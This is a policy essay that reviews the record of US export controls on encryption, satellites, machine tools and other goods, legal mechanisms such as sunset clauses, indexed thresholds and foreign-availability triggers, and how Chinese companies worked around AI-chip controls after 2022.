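The supercomputer limits stopped working, but a control can also leave a rival stronger. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist, thinks this often happens. His essay for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reviews six American controls: on machine tools, communications satellites, encryption, computer chips, imaging satellites and drones. He argues that Washington kept underestimating how well other countries could find substitutes, so American companies lost business while rivals lost little. *H200*, a version of the essay republished for the debate over the Nvidia chip of that name, concludes that the United States should try to capture the market instead.

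A control that eventually fails can still usefully slow a rival for some years, and an industry can shrink for reasons unrelated to export rules. Each of Lewis's cases therefore needs to be checked separately.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and an attacker without it can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

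In the early 1990s the United States generally let companies export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages, and were betting only that foreigners would keep using weak American products, or no encryption at all, for a while longer.

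That bet did fairly well at first. The National Research Council's committee judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide, because few foreign companies built it into general-purpose software and customers preferred American products. But major powers used their own ciphers, which the controls couldn't affect. The committee also couldn't tell how much of the slow uptake was due to the controls, since few people encrypted their data even in the United States, where strong encryption was legal. That comparison is unreliable, though, because the controls may have held back encryption in the United States too. Companies complained that making separate versions for home and abroad was impractical.

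Officials were less successful in choosing a key length. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in the same time with a single $83,000 machine.

The Clinton administration then allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption products until the end of 1998 if they committed to *key recovery*, which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), each company had to submit a plan and show every six months that it was meeting the plan's milestones. The administration hoped that a worldwide system for holding spare keys would develop during the two years.

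The same rule removed the usual test of foreign availability, so companies couldn't use evidence of foreign competition to force a change in the controls. President Clinton had determined that American exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the government couldn't discuss the facts in public without revealing secrets.

In July 1998 EFF, a digital-rights group, showed how weak 56-bit keys had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. Officials had claimed that this would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. EFF was somewhat lucky, because at 88 billion keys a second its machine would have needed nine and a half days to try every possible key. It could have tried every 40-bit key in less than 13 seconds.

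Later that year the administration allowed 56-bit exports to most countries without a commitment to key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. EFF's machine probably wasn't the only reason, since companies and privacy groups had long objected to key recovery and the two-year allowance was about to run out. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any key length to most buyers after a technical review. That was about four and a half years after Doligez's demonstration and eight years after the 40-bit limit began.

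American companies lost some business in the meantime. Brokat, a German start-up, won half of the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) cites this example from a government advisory group and reports 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, 22% more than in December 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and the count doesn't show how many people used the products.

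Lewis goes further and writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. But a 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American companies still dominated the world market. By Lewis's own account, American companies dominated internet software after the controls ended, so they recovered whatever they had lost.

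Export limits on encryption left ordinary internet users less secure years later, an effect nobody seems to have planned for. Netscape had designed its system for secure web connections to work with export-grade keys, and many web servers went on accepting them long after the law changed. *Attack of the week* (2015) describes how this leftover feature became a security flaw. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, such leftovers exposed up to 37% of trusted web servers in 2015, fifteen years after the government lifted the limit.

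### Satellites

American satellite makers waited much longer for relief, because Congress had written their control into law.

In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China work out the causes of this failure and an earlier one. The government fined both companies heavily. Many in Congress feared that the companies had improved China's missiles, and Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000).

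Congress's decision to treat satellites as weapons didn't fit the offence very well. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned rockets, and that the companies' satellite licences hadn't covered rocket data. The munitions rules, known as ITAR, also applied to sales to allies, so Congress was in effect predicting that the change wouldn't drive away many customers.

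The number of customers who left is still disputed. In *Common Ground*, a column in a satellite trade magazine, Mowry (2000) reported that American companies won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The 2000 figure covers a short period in a market with few orders. A later government study found that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05.

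Hoffner gives several reasons for doubting that the control caused most of this fall. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order, so the high share in 1996–98 came largely from satellites ordered when the munitions rules still applied. The dot-com crash then bankrupted several American satellite companies. The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list.

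European companies did try to profit from the rules. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts that would need a munitions licence. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. But the first ITAR-free satellite wasn't launched until April 2005, so these products can explain little of the fall in American launch revenue. By 2013 their maker had abandoned them. The State Department also discovered that the most profitable model had contained American parts all along, because some suppliers had neglected to get licences.

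The controls still did some damage. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems. That was about 17% of their foreign sales but only 1% of the industry's total revenue. The Space Review's estimate for satellite makers alone was $2.5–6.0 billion since 1999. Both figures rely on losses reported by companies that wanted looser rules. Lewis adds that some smaller American component makers left the business, which the recovery in market share wouldn't show.

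Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* explains that the president could take other outdated items off the munitions list but not satellites. Congress first asked for a study of the risks, which the Departments of Defense and State published as *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Congress then restored the president's authority over satellites at the end of 2012, in the defence act for fiscal year 2013. Commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, more than 15 years after leaving it.

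Sales to China remained illegal, which Hoffner thinks made the reform politically possible. The continued ban also suggests that Congress could have avoided much of the cost by choosing a narrower rule in 1999, with a ban for China and ordinary licensing for allies.

### Machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal, and the best can make parts for aircraft, missiles and submarines. In the most famous failure to control them, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling submarine propellers in 1983, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The contract was worth less than $18 million and involved no American exporter. Tech Monitor reports that the export papers described a much simpler machine. An investigation for Toshiba Machine's parent company later found evidence of burned records and silenced whistle-blowers, according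 to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*. The Pentagon claimed that the equipment had made Soviet submarines harder to track.

Lewis writes that the United States tightened its own controls after the scandal broke in 1987 and drove American machine-tool companies out of business. The industry did collapse. Finegold, Brendley and colleagues (1994) note in *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* that the United States was the world's largest producer at the start of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japanese or German firms.

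But the collapse came too early to fit Lewis's explanation. Alexander (1990), in *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, found that imports had grown from about 10% of American purchases in the mid-1970s to 50% by 1986, before the Toshiba sale became public. Japanese companies had designed smaller, cheaper computer-controlled machines for small workshops, and they kept stocks ready for immediate delivery. American companies responded a decade or more late. The strong dollar also hurt them, as did manufacturers' declining use of machined metal.

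Alexander also estimated that without the existing controls, American companies might have sold the Soviet bloc another $75–80 million of machine tools a year, about 3.5% of the industry's shipments. This assumes they would have had the same 5% share there as in world trade. If they had regained the 10% share they held at the height of détente, their sales to the bloc would have reached about $200 million a year in the late 1980s, still less than a tenth of shipments.

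These estimates leave out slower damage. The National Academies reported signs that some foreign customers chose American suppliers last when other things were equal. Even so, lost exports to the Soviet bloc can't account for the loss of half the home market.

A later control on machine tools fits Lewis's argument better. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for BIS, examined machines that can move a tool or workpiece along five axes at once. By then, China and Taiwan could make some types that were as accurate as American ones. American exporters were losing market share and waited longer for licences to sell to China than their foreign competitors did. Yet BIS had denied only 3 of 217 applications between 2001 and 2007.

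As with supercomputers, part of the problem was the choice of measure. The rule counted a machine's axes but ignored its accuracy, so it treated crude and precise machines alike. Watts and colleagues recommended adding an accuracy limit and making it easier to export the types that China could already make.

### Drones, jet engines and lithography

Lewis argues that Turkey built its own drone industry because the United States refused to sell it American drones, and that similar refusals helped create competitors in Israel and China. Turkey's Bayraktar drones are cheaper than American ones and, many observers think, better. Turkey may well support Lewis's argument, but Israel is a poor example because its companies had been making drones since the 1970s. China would have had strong military reasons to build drones even if it could have bought American ones.

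Lewis counts the controls on jet-engine components among the few that succeeded. The Bureau of Export Administration had a separate control for *hot-section* technology, which covers the parts of an engine exposed to burning gas. Lewis attributes the success to controlling the know-how needed to make these parts as well as the parts themselves. A buyer can take an engine apart without learning how to produce blades that survive inside it. But such blades are hard enough to make that rivals might have struggled for years without any controls, so this difficulty may explain some of the delay that Lewis credits to the rules.

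ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are equally hard to copy. The Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019, at Washington's urging. A Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has no other foreign supplier, whereas a bank that couldn't get strong encryption from Netscape could buy it from Brokat. The control has held so far, although Chinese factories can partly get around it by using older machines. It is too early to know how many years China will need to build a replacement.

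### The allied embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through an informal body called the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* traces CoCom to post-war talks between the United States, Britain and France. The embargo was based on a prediction that allied governments would keep to common limits even when their own companies wanted to sell.

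America's allies only partly matched its controls on machine tools. *The Crumbling Embargo*, a study of machinery exports to the Soviet Union, describes how allied sales grew quickly in the 1960s while the United States kept stricter rules. In 1982, by Alexander's figures, American companies sold the Soviet Union 12 machine tools worth $1.3 million. In the same period, West Germany was selling the Soviet bloc $350–500 million worth a year. CoCom restricted only certain types of machine, so many of these sales would have been legal, but they left the stricter American policy with little effect.

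The CIA (1981) judged that restrictions on ordinary, non-strategic trade would make Soviet economic problems appreciably worse if Western countries broadly supported and maintained them. It considered oil and gas equipment the most promising single target. It expected American restrictions alone to do little. The United States nevertheless tried to stop exports of pipeline machinery in the 1980s, and it failed because it couldn't get suppliers in other countries to cooperate.

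Estimates of CoCom's military effect are much weaker. The Pentagon claimed that export controls had saved the United States billions of dollars in defence costs, presumably because a better-equipped enemy would have required more spending. In 1987 a panel that included veteran defence officials questioned those estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel said in its draft report that strict American controls could improve security only in the shrinking number of cases where the United States alone had the technology.

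Lithography shows that export controls can work on technology that isn't American if the country that has it cooperates. The panel's reasoning otherwise fits most of the cases well. American controls worked poorly where companies in friendly countries could sell a substitute, as with machine tools and some encryption. They worked better where there were very few suppliers or the skills needed to make the technology were hard to learn.

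### Do controls usually backfire?

Lewis's cases can't show how often controls fail, because he introduces them as "salient examples of export control failures". A fair test would start from a list of all major controls, including those that nobody remembers because they worked. Such a list would be hard to make, because lost sales appear in company accounts and lobbying campaigns, while a weapon that a rival failed to build leaves little public evidence. Leaks can stay hidden too. If nobody had exposed Toshiba Machine, the control on propeller-milling equipment might look like a success.

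Lewis also says that these controls didn't affect opponents' capabilities, but his evidence is weak. Market shares can't show whether the 1999 satellite law slowed Chinese missile development, and Hoffner recommends more research on how far the rules held China back. Lewis himself accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, though not by enough to justify the cost. This position is easier to defend, but it requires an estimate of what the delay was worth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) similarly says that controls on weapons of mass destruction and missiles couldn't completely block proliferation but made it harder.

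When an export control is meant to delay a technology's spread, the arrival of foreign substitutes doesn't by itself prove that the control failed. Intelligence officials expected strong encryption to spread eventually, and they wanted more years in which they could read messages. Only people with access to secret records could judge how valuable those extra years were. For AI chips, the value of a delay depends heavily on the returns to compute.

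The history better supports a narrower version of Lewis's argument, which is that controls that also burden trade with allies encourage foreign companies to design products without American parts, and reduce American exporters' sales without denying much to the intended target. There is less support for the fear that such losses are permanent, because American software and satellite companies recovered, and the machine-tool industry, which didn't, had larger problems. Chips could turn out differently if Chinese manufacturers use a protected home market to reach a scale that Alcatel and Brokat never had.

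Governments have also been slow to correct their mistakes. In the table below, "too strict" means a policy restricted trade for too little security benefit, and "too loose" means it let through something it should have stopped. Officials seldom wrote down their forecasts, so most of the forecasts listed are inferred from the policy. The years run from the start of the policy (for Toshiba, from the sale) to the main correction.

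The two scandals led to tighter rules within about four years. Corrections that loosened rules took between two years, for an allowance with a fixed end date, and almost sixteen, for a control that only Congress could change. With so few cases, that difference may be partly due to chance.

| Case | Forecast | Direction of error | Years to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer limit of 1996 | The limit would stay enforceable | Too strict | 3.5 (1996–1999) |
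| 40-bit encryption limit | Foreign buyers would keep accepting weak keys | Too strict | About 8 (1992–2000) |
| Key-recovery condition | A worldwide key-recovery system would develop | Too strict | About 2 (1996–1998) |
| Satellites on the Commerce list | Commercial licensing would protect missile know-how | Too loose | About 3 (1996–1999) |
| Satellites on the munitions list | Few customers would leave | Too strict | Almost 16 (1999–2014) |
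| Toshiba's machine-tool sale | Allies would enforce the common rules | Too loose | About 4 (1983–1987) |
| Five-axis machine tools | China couldn't make comparable machines | Too strict | Uncorrected in 2009 |
| Drones | Countries refused American drones would go without | Too strict, in Lewis's view | No clear date |
| CoCom | Allies would keep to common limits | Too loose | Never fully corrected |
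| Jet-engine know-how | Rivals would struggle to develop it alone | No clear error | None needed so far |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | China would take many years to build its own machines | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

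## How expiry dates, moving thresholds and triggers have worked in law

The United States took almost sixteen years to loosen its satellite rules and about eight to drop its 40-bit limit on encryption. Lawmakers can try to avoid such delays by writing the correction into the rule. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. An *indexed threshold* follows an outside measure by formula, such as the speed of the best chip sold elsewhere. A *trigger clause* tightens, loosens or reopens a rule when a stated condition is met. American export law has contained all three, and their record suggests how an adjustable chip control might behave.

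### Who has to act

An expiry date shifts the burden of finding a majority from a law's opponents to its supporters. As the legal scholar Jacob Gersen explained in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), supporters of a permanent law do the political work of passing it only once, and its opponents then need the votes to repeal it. If the law is temporary, its supporters have to find the votes again each time it expires.

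If the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 80% chance of backing a change, the chance that all three back it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A control that expires unless they pass a new law would therefore lapse about half the time, even though each of them probably wants to keep it. Repeal of a permanent control would fail just as often, even if each of them probably wanted to end it. Real votes aren't independent, but the default, whether expiry or continuation, still applies whenever the three can't agree.

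Gersen thought temporary laws were especially useful against newly recognised risks, because legislators can learn more before they vote again. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), sees a similar role for them in regulating new technology, as long as someone evaluates them before they expire. In US export law, renewal has seldom worked this way.

### An export law that kept running out

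The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president control exports of civilian goods with military uses, but only for a limited time. Congress let it lapse in 1983 and again in 1984, and President Reagan kept the controls in force by emergency order until Congress renewed the act through the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. It expired again in September 1990 (Congressional Research Service, *The Export Administration Act*, 2010).

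President George H. W. Bush then turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency. He had to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and he named the expiry of the export law. Congress had foreseen this use of the emergency act when passing it in 1977.

| Period | Legal basis for the controls |
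|---|---|
| September 1990 to 1993 | Emergency order |
| 1993 to August 1994 | Two short extensions of the 1979 act |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | Emergency order |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | Another extension of the 1979 act |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | Emergency order |
| Since August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act, with no expiry date |

In the 24 years before August 2018, the 1979 act was in force for about nine months. The emergency orders also had to be renewed, but the president could renew them alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Legal Authority* (2013) lists 17 yearly renewals between 1995 and 2012, one for every year in which renewal was required.

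Because the controls continued anyway, the expiry date put little pressure on Congress. The House passed a replacement bill in 1996, but the Senate didn't vote on it. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another by 20 votes to 0, but it didn't reach the floor because several senators had security concerns. In 2001 the Senate passed a bill by 85 to 14, but it stalled in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* listed leaving the controls under emergency authority as an option for Congress.

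The lapses did cause problems. Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals to do their jobs. The government had a weaker legal basis for keeping licence applications confidential and for resisting lawsuits. American officials were also urging Russia and China to strengthen their export laws while the US law had expired.

Some of these problems shrank over time. A federal appeals court upheld the confidentiality of licence applications in 2003. In 2007 Congress raised the maximum civil penalty under the emergency act from $50,000 to $250,000, above the $100,000 that the lapsed law allowed for breaches of national security controls. These changes made the controls easier to run without a new export law, which reduced the pressure to pass one.

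The 2018 act ended this cycle because it has no expiry date. The chip controls are based on that act, so Congress has no deadline for reconsidering them. But permanent laws can stay in force long after the measures they rely on are dropped. The 1997 computer notice law had no expiry date either. In June 2017 President Trump was still delegating responsibility for the reports it required, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, more than eleven years after governments had agreed to abandon MTOPS.

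An expiry date for the chip controls would therefore achieve little if officials could restore the same restrictions under another law. They could still use the emergency act, and BIS could issue a nearly identical rule the next day. Congress would have to close both routes if it wanted expiry to end the controls, and people who believe returns to compute are high would then have good reason to fear an accidental lapse.

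### A temporary control on AI software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own sunset procedure for new technologies. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for sensitive items that didn't fit any existing entry on the control list. Exporters need a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada, and officials review applications case by case.

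In January 2020 BIS used the category for AI software that helps analyse satellite images. The control covered only programs that let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses, then adjusted these examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained a neural network on them, and found similar objects in other images.

The control would expire after a year unless BIS renewed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) sets out the conditions:

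- BIS may renew a temporary control twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed it to the relevant international group.
- After three years, the head of BIS has to determine that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy.
- BIS has to publish every extension.
- If BIS does nothing, the item falls into the residual category EAR99, whose contents most foreign buyers can get without a licence.

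BIS renewed the software control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement held no formal meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the American proposal. BIS gave these delays as its reason for the second renewal and offered no new assessment of what the software could do or who else was selling it.

The 2022 notice describes the extension as "merely technical" and as changing nobody's rights or obligations, but without the extension, exporters could have stopped applying for most licences that day. Officials who see renewal as paperwork are unlikely to use it to reconsider a policy.

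The procedure is still useful because it makes the government ask other countries to adopt the control, and because it becomes stricter after three years, when a senior official has to justify the control. Asking other countries matters because unilateral controls have often failed when foreign companies could supply a substitute. But the government can meet the condition for the early renewals just by submitting a proposal, whether or not any ally accepts it.

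### When foreign buyers can get the goods elsewhere

The U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979) also contained triggers for loosening controls. The main one was foreign availability: if the commerce secretary found that a controlled country could get enough goods of sufficient quality elsewhere to make a licence requirement ineffective, the requirement had to end. The president could keep it by determining that removing it would harm national security. If he did, he had to negotiate with the supplying countries, and the secretary had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost.

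This gave the president an easy way out, and Congress later narrowed it. By 1988 the law had deadlines and, in several places, a default that favoured the exporter:

- An exporter could allege foreign availability, and the secretary had four months to decide and another month to publish the result. If the secretary missed the final deadline, the licence requirement ended. An international review could extend the process, but only to nine months in all.
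- If the president kept a control despite foreign availability, he had six months to persuade the other suppliers to restrict their sales. He could add twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks were making progress. After that the requirement had to end, even if he still considered the goods dangerous.
- A control that the United States maintained alone expired after six months. The government could keep renewing it if the secretary had found no foreign availability, or renew it twice while negotiating with other countries.

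Congress also changed the burden of proof. The original act treated an exporter's uncorroborated claim as insufficient evidence. The amended version, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security compilation, required the secretary to accept a written claim with reasonable support unless reliable evidence contradicted it. A foreign manufacturer's catalogue could count as support.

For AI chips, the burden of proof could decide whether a control stays, because estimates of Huawei's production differ so widely that neither side could easily prove whether China has "sufficient" chips. The control would probably stay if exporters had to prove that China has enough, but it might be lifted if BIS had to prove that China doesn't. Believers and doubters could therefore agree on the same trigger and still disagree about who has to supply the evidence.

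The strict version of the foreign-availability test was in force for only about two years, from August 1988, when it took its final form, until the Export Administration Act lapsed in September 1990. Emergency orders then continued the old system as far as the law allowed, but a president can remove limits set by presidential order more easily than limits set by statute. President Clinton did so in 1996, when he exempted encryption from the test for reasons he said had to stay secret.

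Clinton may have been right about the danger, but outsiders couldn't check. The law was meant to make the government respond to evidence about foreign products, but his order let it respond to secret evidence. A chip trigger based on secret estimates of Chinese production would have the same weakness, because officials who wanted to keep or drop the control could choose the estimate that suited them.

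Foreign availability did sometimes lead to looser rules. In May 2009 BIS lifted some licence requirements on cheaper thermal cameras, such as those firefighters use, for sales to 36 allied countries, while tightening controls on better cameras. The Congressional Research Service saw the change as a sign that the existing system could respond to foreign competition, but quoted an industry source who said that getting BIS to engage took three years and that agreement with the Defense Department took another three. The statutory procedure would have given the secretary five months, or nine with an international review. The source had an interest in faster decontrol, and the case may not have gone through the formal procedure, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what the deadlines might have achieved.

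A proposal for a broader trigger failed. Bills in the late 1990s and early 2000s would have loosened controls on *mass-market* goods, meaning goods that companies sold in large volumes or to many buyers. Some members of Congress feared that this would remove controls from sensitive goods on a large scale, and the disagreement made it harder to replace the 1979 act. Legislators have to accept an automatic trigger before they know which products it will affect, so those who fear the results have good reason to block it.

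In 2018 Congress repealed the section of the 1979 act that contained these deadlines. Its replacement includes a sensible statement of policy that unilateral controls on widely available goods tend to be less effective, but the statement doesn't set an end date for any control.

### Limits that rise every year

The same section of the 1979 act allowed *indexing*. Commerce could raise the performance limits for controlled goods every year, and goods that fell below the new limits would come off the list. The aim was to remove obsolete products without debating each one again.

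The law said that regulations "may, where appropriate" provide for yearly increases in the limits, so Commerce didn't have to raise them. If it did, another department could still object to removing a product from the list, and the secretary could then keep it there. Computers were an obvious candidate for indexing, yet the limit for civilian buyers in China stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 until July 1999.

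The Stanford forecast of 1995 makes it possible to estimate what an index would have done. It expected the speed of uncontrollable computers to double at least every 28 months. If officials had put that rate into a formula in January 1996, the limit after m months would have been

7,000 × 2^(m/28)

| Date | Limit under the formula (MTOPS) | Actual civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 19,800 | 12,300 |
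| August 2000 | 27,300 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 41,600 | 190,000 |

The formula would have avoided the 42-month freeze, and by August 2000 it would have come within 3% of the limit that officials chose. It would then have fallen far below the official limit, which the government raised to account for clusters and for servers with many processors. An index can keep a limit current when officials are slow, as long as technology improves in the expected way, but it doesn't adjust when buyers find a different way to get the same computing power.

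An index for AI chips would also need the right benchmark. If the limit rose with the speed of Nvidia's best chip, China could buy better chips every year even if its own industry made no progress. Tying the limit to the best Chinese chip would be closer to the idea behind foreign availability, but someone would have to check that Huawei could make that chip in large numbers.

### A limit tied to the best open model

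The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a more recent moving threshold. Besides chips, it controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

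The reasoning resembles that of the foreign-availability test. If a Chinese company can download an equally good model, withholding a closed one achieves little. The moving limit would have been easier to apply than the 1979 version because the publication of a model is public, so officials wouldn't have needed four months to establish that a foreign buyer could get it.

But the developers of open models would have controlled the threshold. An American or Chinese company could have freed its rivals' closed models from the control by publishing a stronger open one. The threshold could also only have risen, since nobody can reliably withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. That makes sense for a measure of what is available, but the rule had no way to tighten if returns to compute turned out higher than officials expected.

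A moving limit also needs a measure of which model is "best". Training compute is a simple measure, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given performance, so an open model could match a closed one trained with far more. Test scores are closer to what governments care about, but developers can train for particular tests, and a model may do well on one test and badly on another.

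None of these problems had a chance to appear in practice. Although the Diffusion Rule's threshold could adjust to new models, the new Trump administration disliked the whole scheme and dropped it just before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster, companies weren't sure which parts of the rule were still valid in the 18 months before BIS formally removed the control on model weights in November 2026, since some parts repeated earlier BIS guidance.

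### Suspensions that became bargaining deadlines

In November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, BIS suspended for a year its *affiliates rule*, which had restricted companies at least half owned by listed firms since September. China suspended some of its controls on mineral exports at around the same time as the US suspension. Both governments extended their suspensions in November 2026, as the table shows.

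| Suspended measure | First suspension ended | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery technology and some industrial diamonds | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's near-ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

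If either government lets its suspension run out, trade becomes more restricted, whereas trade would have become freer if BIS had failed to renew its control on the satellite-image software. Each government can therefore threaten the other without taking any new action.

The extensions had no visible connection to new evidence about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extra two months. More than a year after issuing the original rule, BIS still hadn't considered the public comments on it, and deferred them to a later rulemaking. China's commerce ministry was equally brief, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The article described the move as part of negotiations over a lasting trade deal and said Trump and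 Xi were expected to meet in Shenzhen later that month.

The two sides' deadlines only partly match. 王 (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* that China separately extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium and related materials. If Washington lets the affiliates rule return on 10 January, Beijing will have another 17 days to decide whether to restore those restrictions as well.

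Dated suspensions can help diplomacy by letting two governments step back from a confrontation without giving up their threats, and a short extension keeps the talks going. But they do little to make a policy follow the evidence. The affiliates rule is meant to stop listed companies from buying restricted goods through subsidiaries, and whether they are doing so doesn't depend on the state of the mineral talks.

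A sunset date on the main chip controls could turn into the same kind of deadline. Beijing would know when Washington had to decide, and could offer concessions or threaten retaliation shortly beforehand. A government that wanted the date to prompt a review of AI progress would need a way to keep that review separate from trade talks.

### A proposed freeze

In December 2025 the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and the Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS bill, which would temporarily stop the administration from loosening chip controls. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran and North Korea AI chips more powerful than those they could already buy. After that, Commerce would have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules.

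If Congress had passed the bill at once, BIS couldn't have opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. The freeze would have lasted until mid-2028, covering the period when the AI Futures Project expects AI to start replacing the best human AI researchers. Two and a half years of certainty could be worth a lot to someone who shares that forecast.

When the freeze ended, Commerce could change the controls again, but the existing limits would stay until it did. This default protects against an accidental lapse, so it should appeal to believers. Doubters would get much less from it, since the freeze would include no way to adjust the limits if returns to compute fell or Huawei's production rose sharply during the 30 months.

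A fixed limit also restricts less over such a long period. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to about a thirteenth of its starting level in 30 months. Chips that were too weak for some dangerous task at the start could be adequate by the end. The freeze would stop officials from allowing sales of better chips to China, but China could do more and more with the permitted ones.

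### What changing dates cost companies

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress warned that unclear export policy could discourage American businesses and declared a policy of minimising uncertainty. Yet the same act made foreign-policy controls expire every year unless the president extended them. Before each extension, he had to consider, among other things, whether the control was likely to work, how other countries would react and whether the United States could enforce it. These were sensible questions, but an exporter with a three-year contract still couldn't know whether the control would outlast the contract.

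An expiry date can help companies plan if they know what will happen when it arrives. BIS has recently given them little warning. It filed its second renewal of the satellite-software control on 5 January 2022, one day before the control was due to expire. It filed the extension of the suspension for affiliates on the afternoon of Thursday 5 November 2026, with the suspension due to end the following Monday. A company selling to Chinese subsidiaries had to prepare in case the stricter rule returned in November, and then again in case it returned in January.

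Permanent rules can change suddenly too. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips took effect the day it was published. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS accepted comments for 60 days. BIS therefore had at most a month after comments closed to correct any mistakes they revealed before the licensing deadline.

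Removing expiry dates wouldn't make chip policy predictable, because they aren't the only source of uncertainty. Companies would benefit more from knowing several months ahead whether officials intend to renew a rule. But the same notice would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile if they expected the rule to become stricter. Announcing a decision early is therefore safer when officials plan to keep or loosen a control than when they plan to tighten it.

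## What the controls have done to Chinese computing since 2022

Each version of the chip controls left Chinese companies some way to use American chips, and officials took between one and four years to change the rule.

| Restriction | What it left open | How companies used the gap | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limits on processing power and connection speed | Powerful chips with slower connections | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China | October 2023 |
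| October 2023 limits based on TPP | Slower chips with fast memory | Nvidia sold the H20 in China | April 2025 |
| Licences for shipments to China | Shipments to other countries | Middlemen smuggled chips onwards | November 2026, for five countries |
| Licences for shipments to China | Chips in foreign data centres | Chinese companies rented them | November 2026 |

### Chips designed to fit the rules

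Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 on versions of its A100 and H100 chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. For AI work, they could calculate as fast as the originals. Slower connections slow down training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other's results. Good engineers can shorten the wait, as DeepSeek did when it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it based R1.

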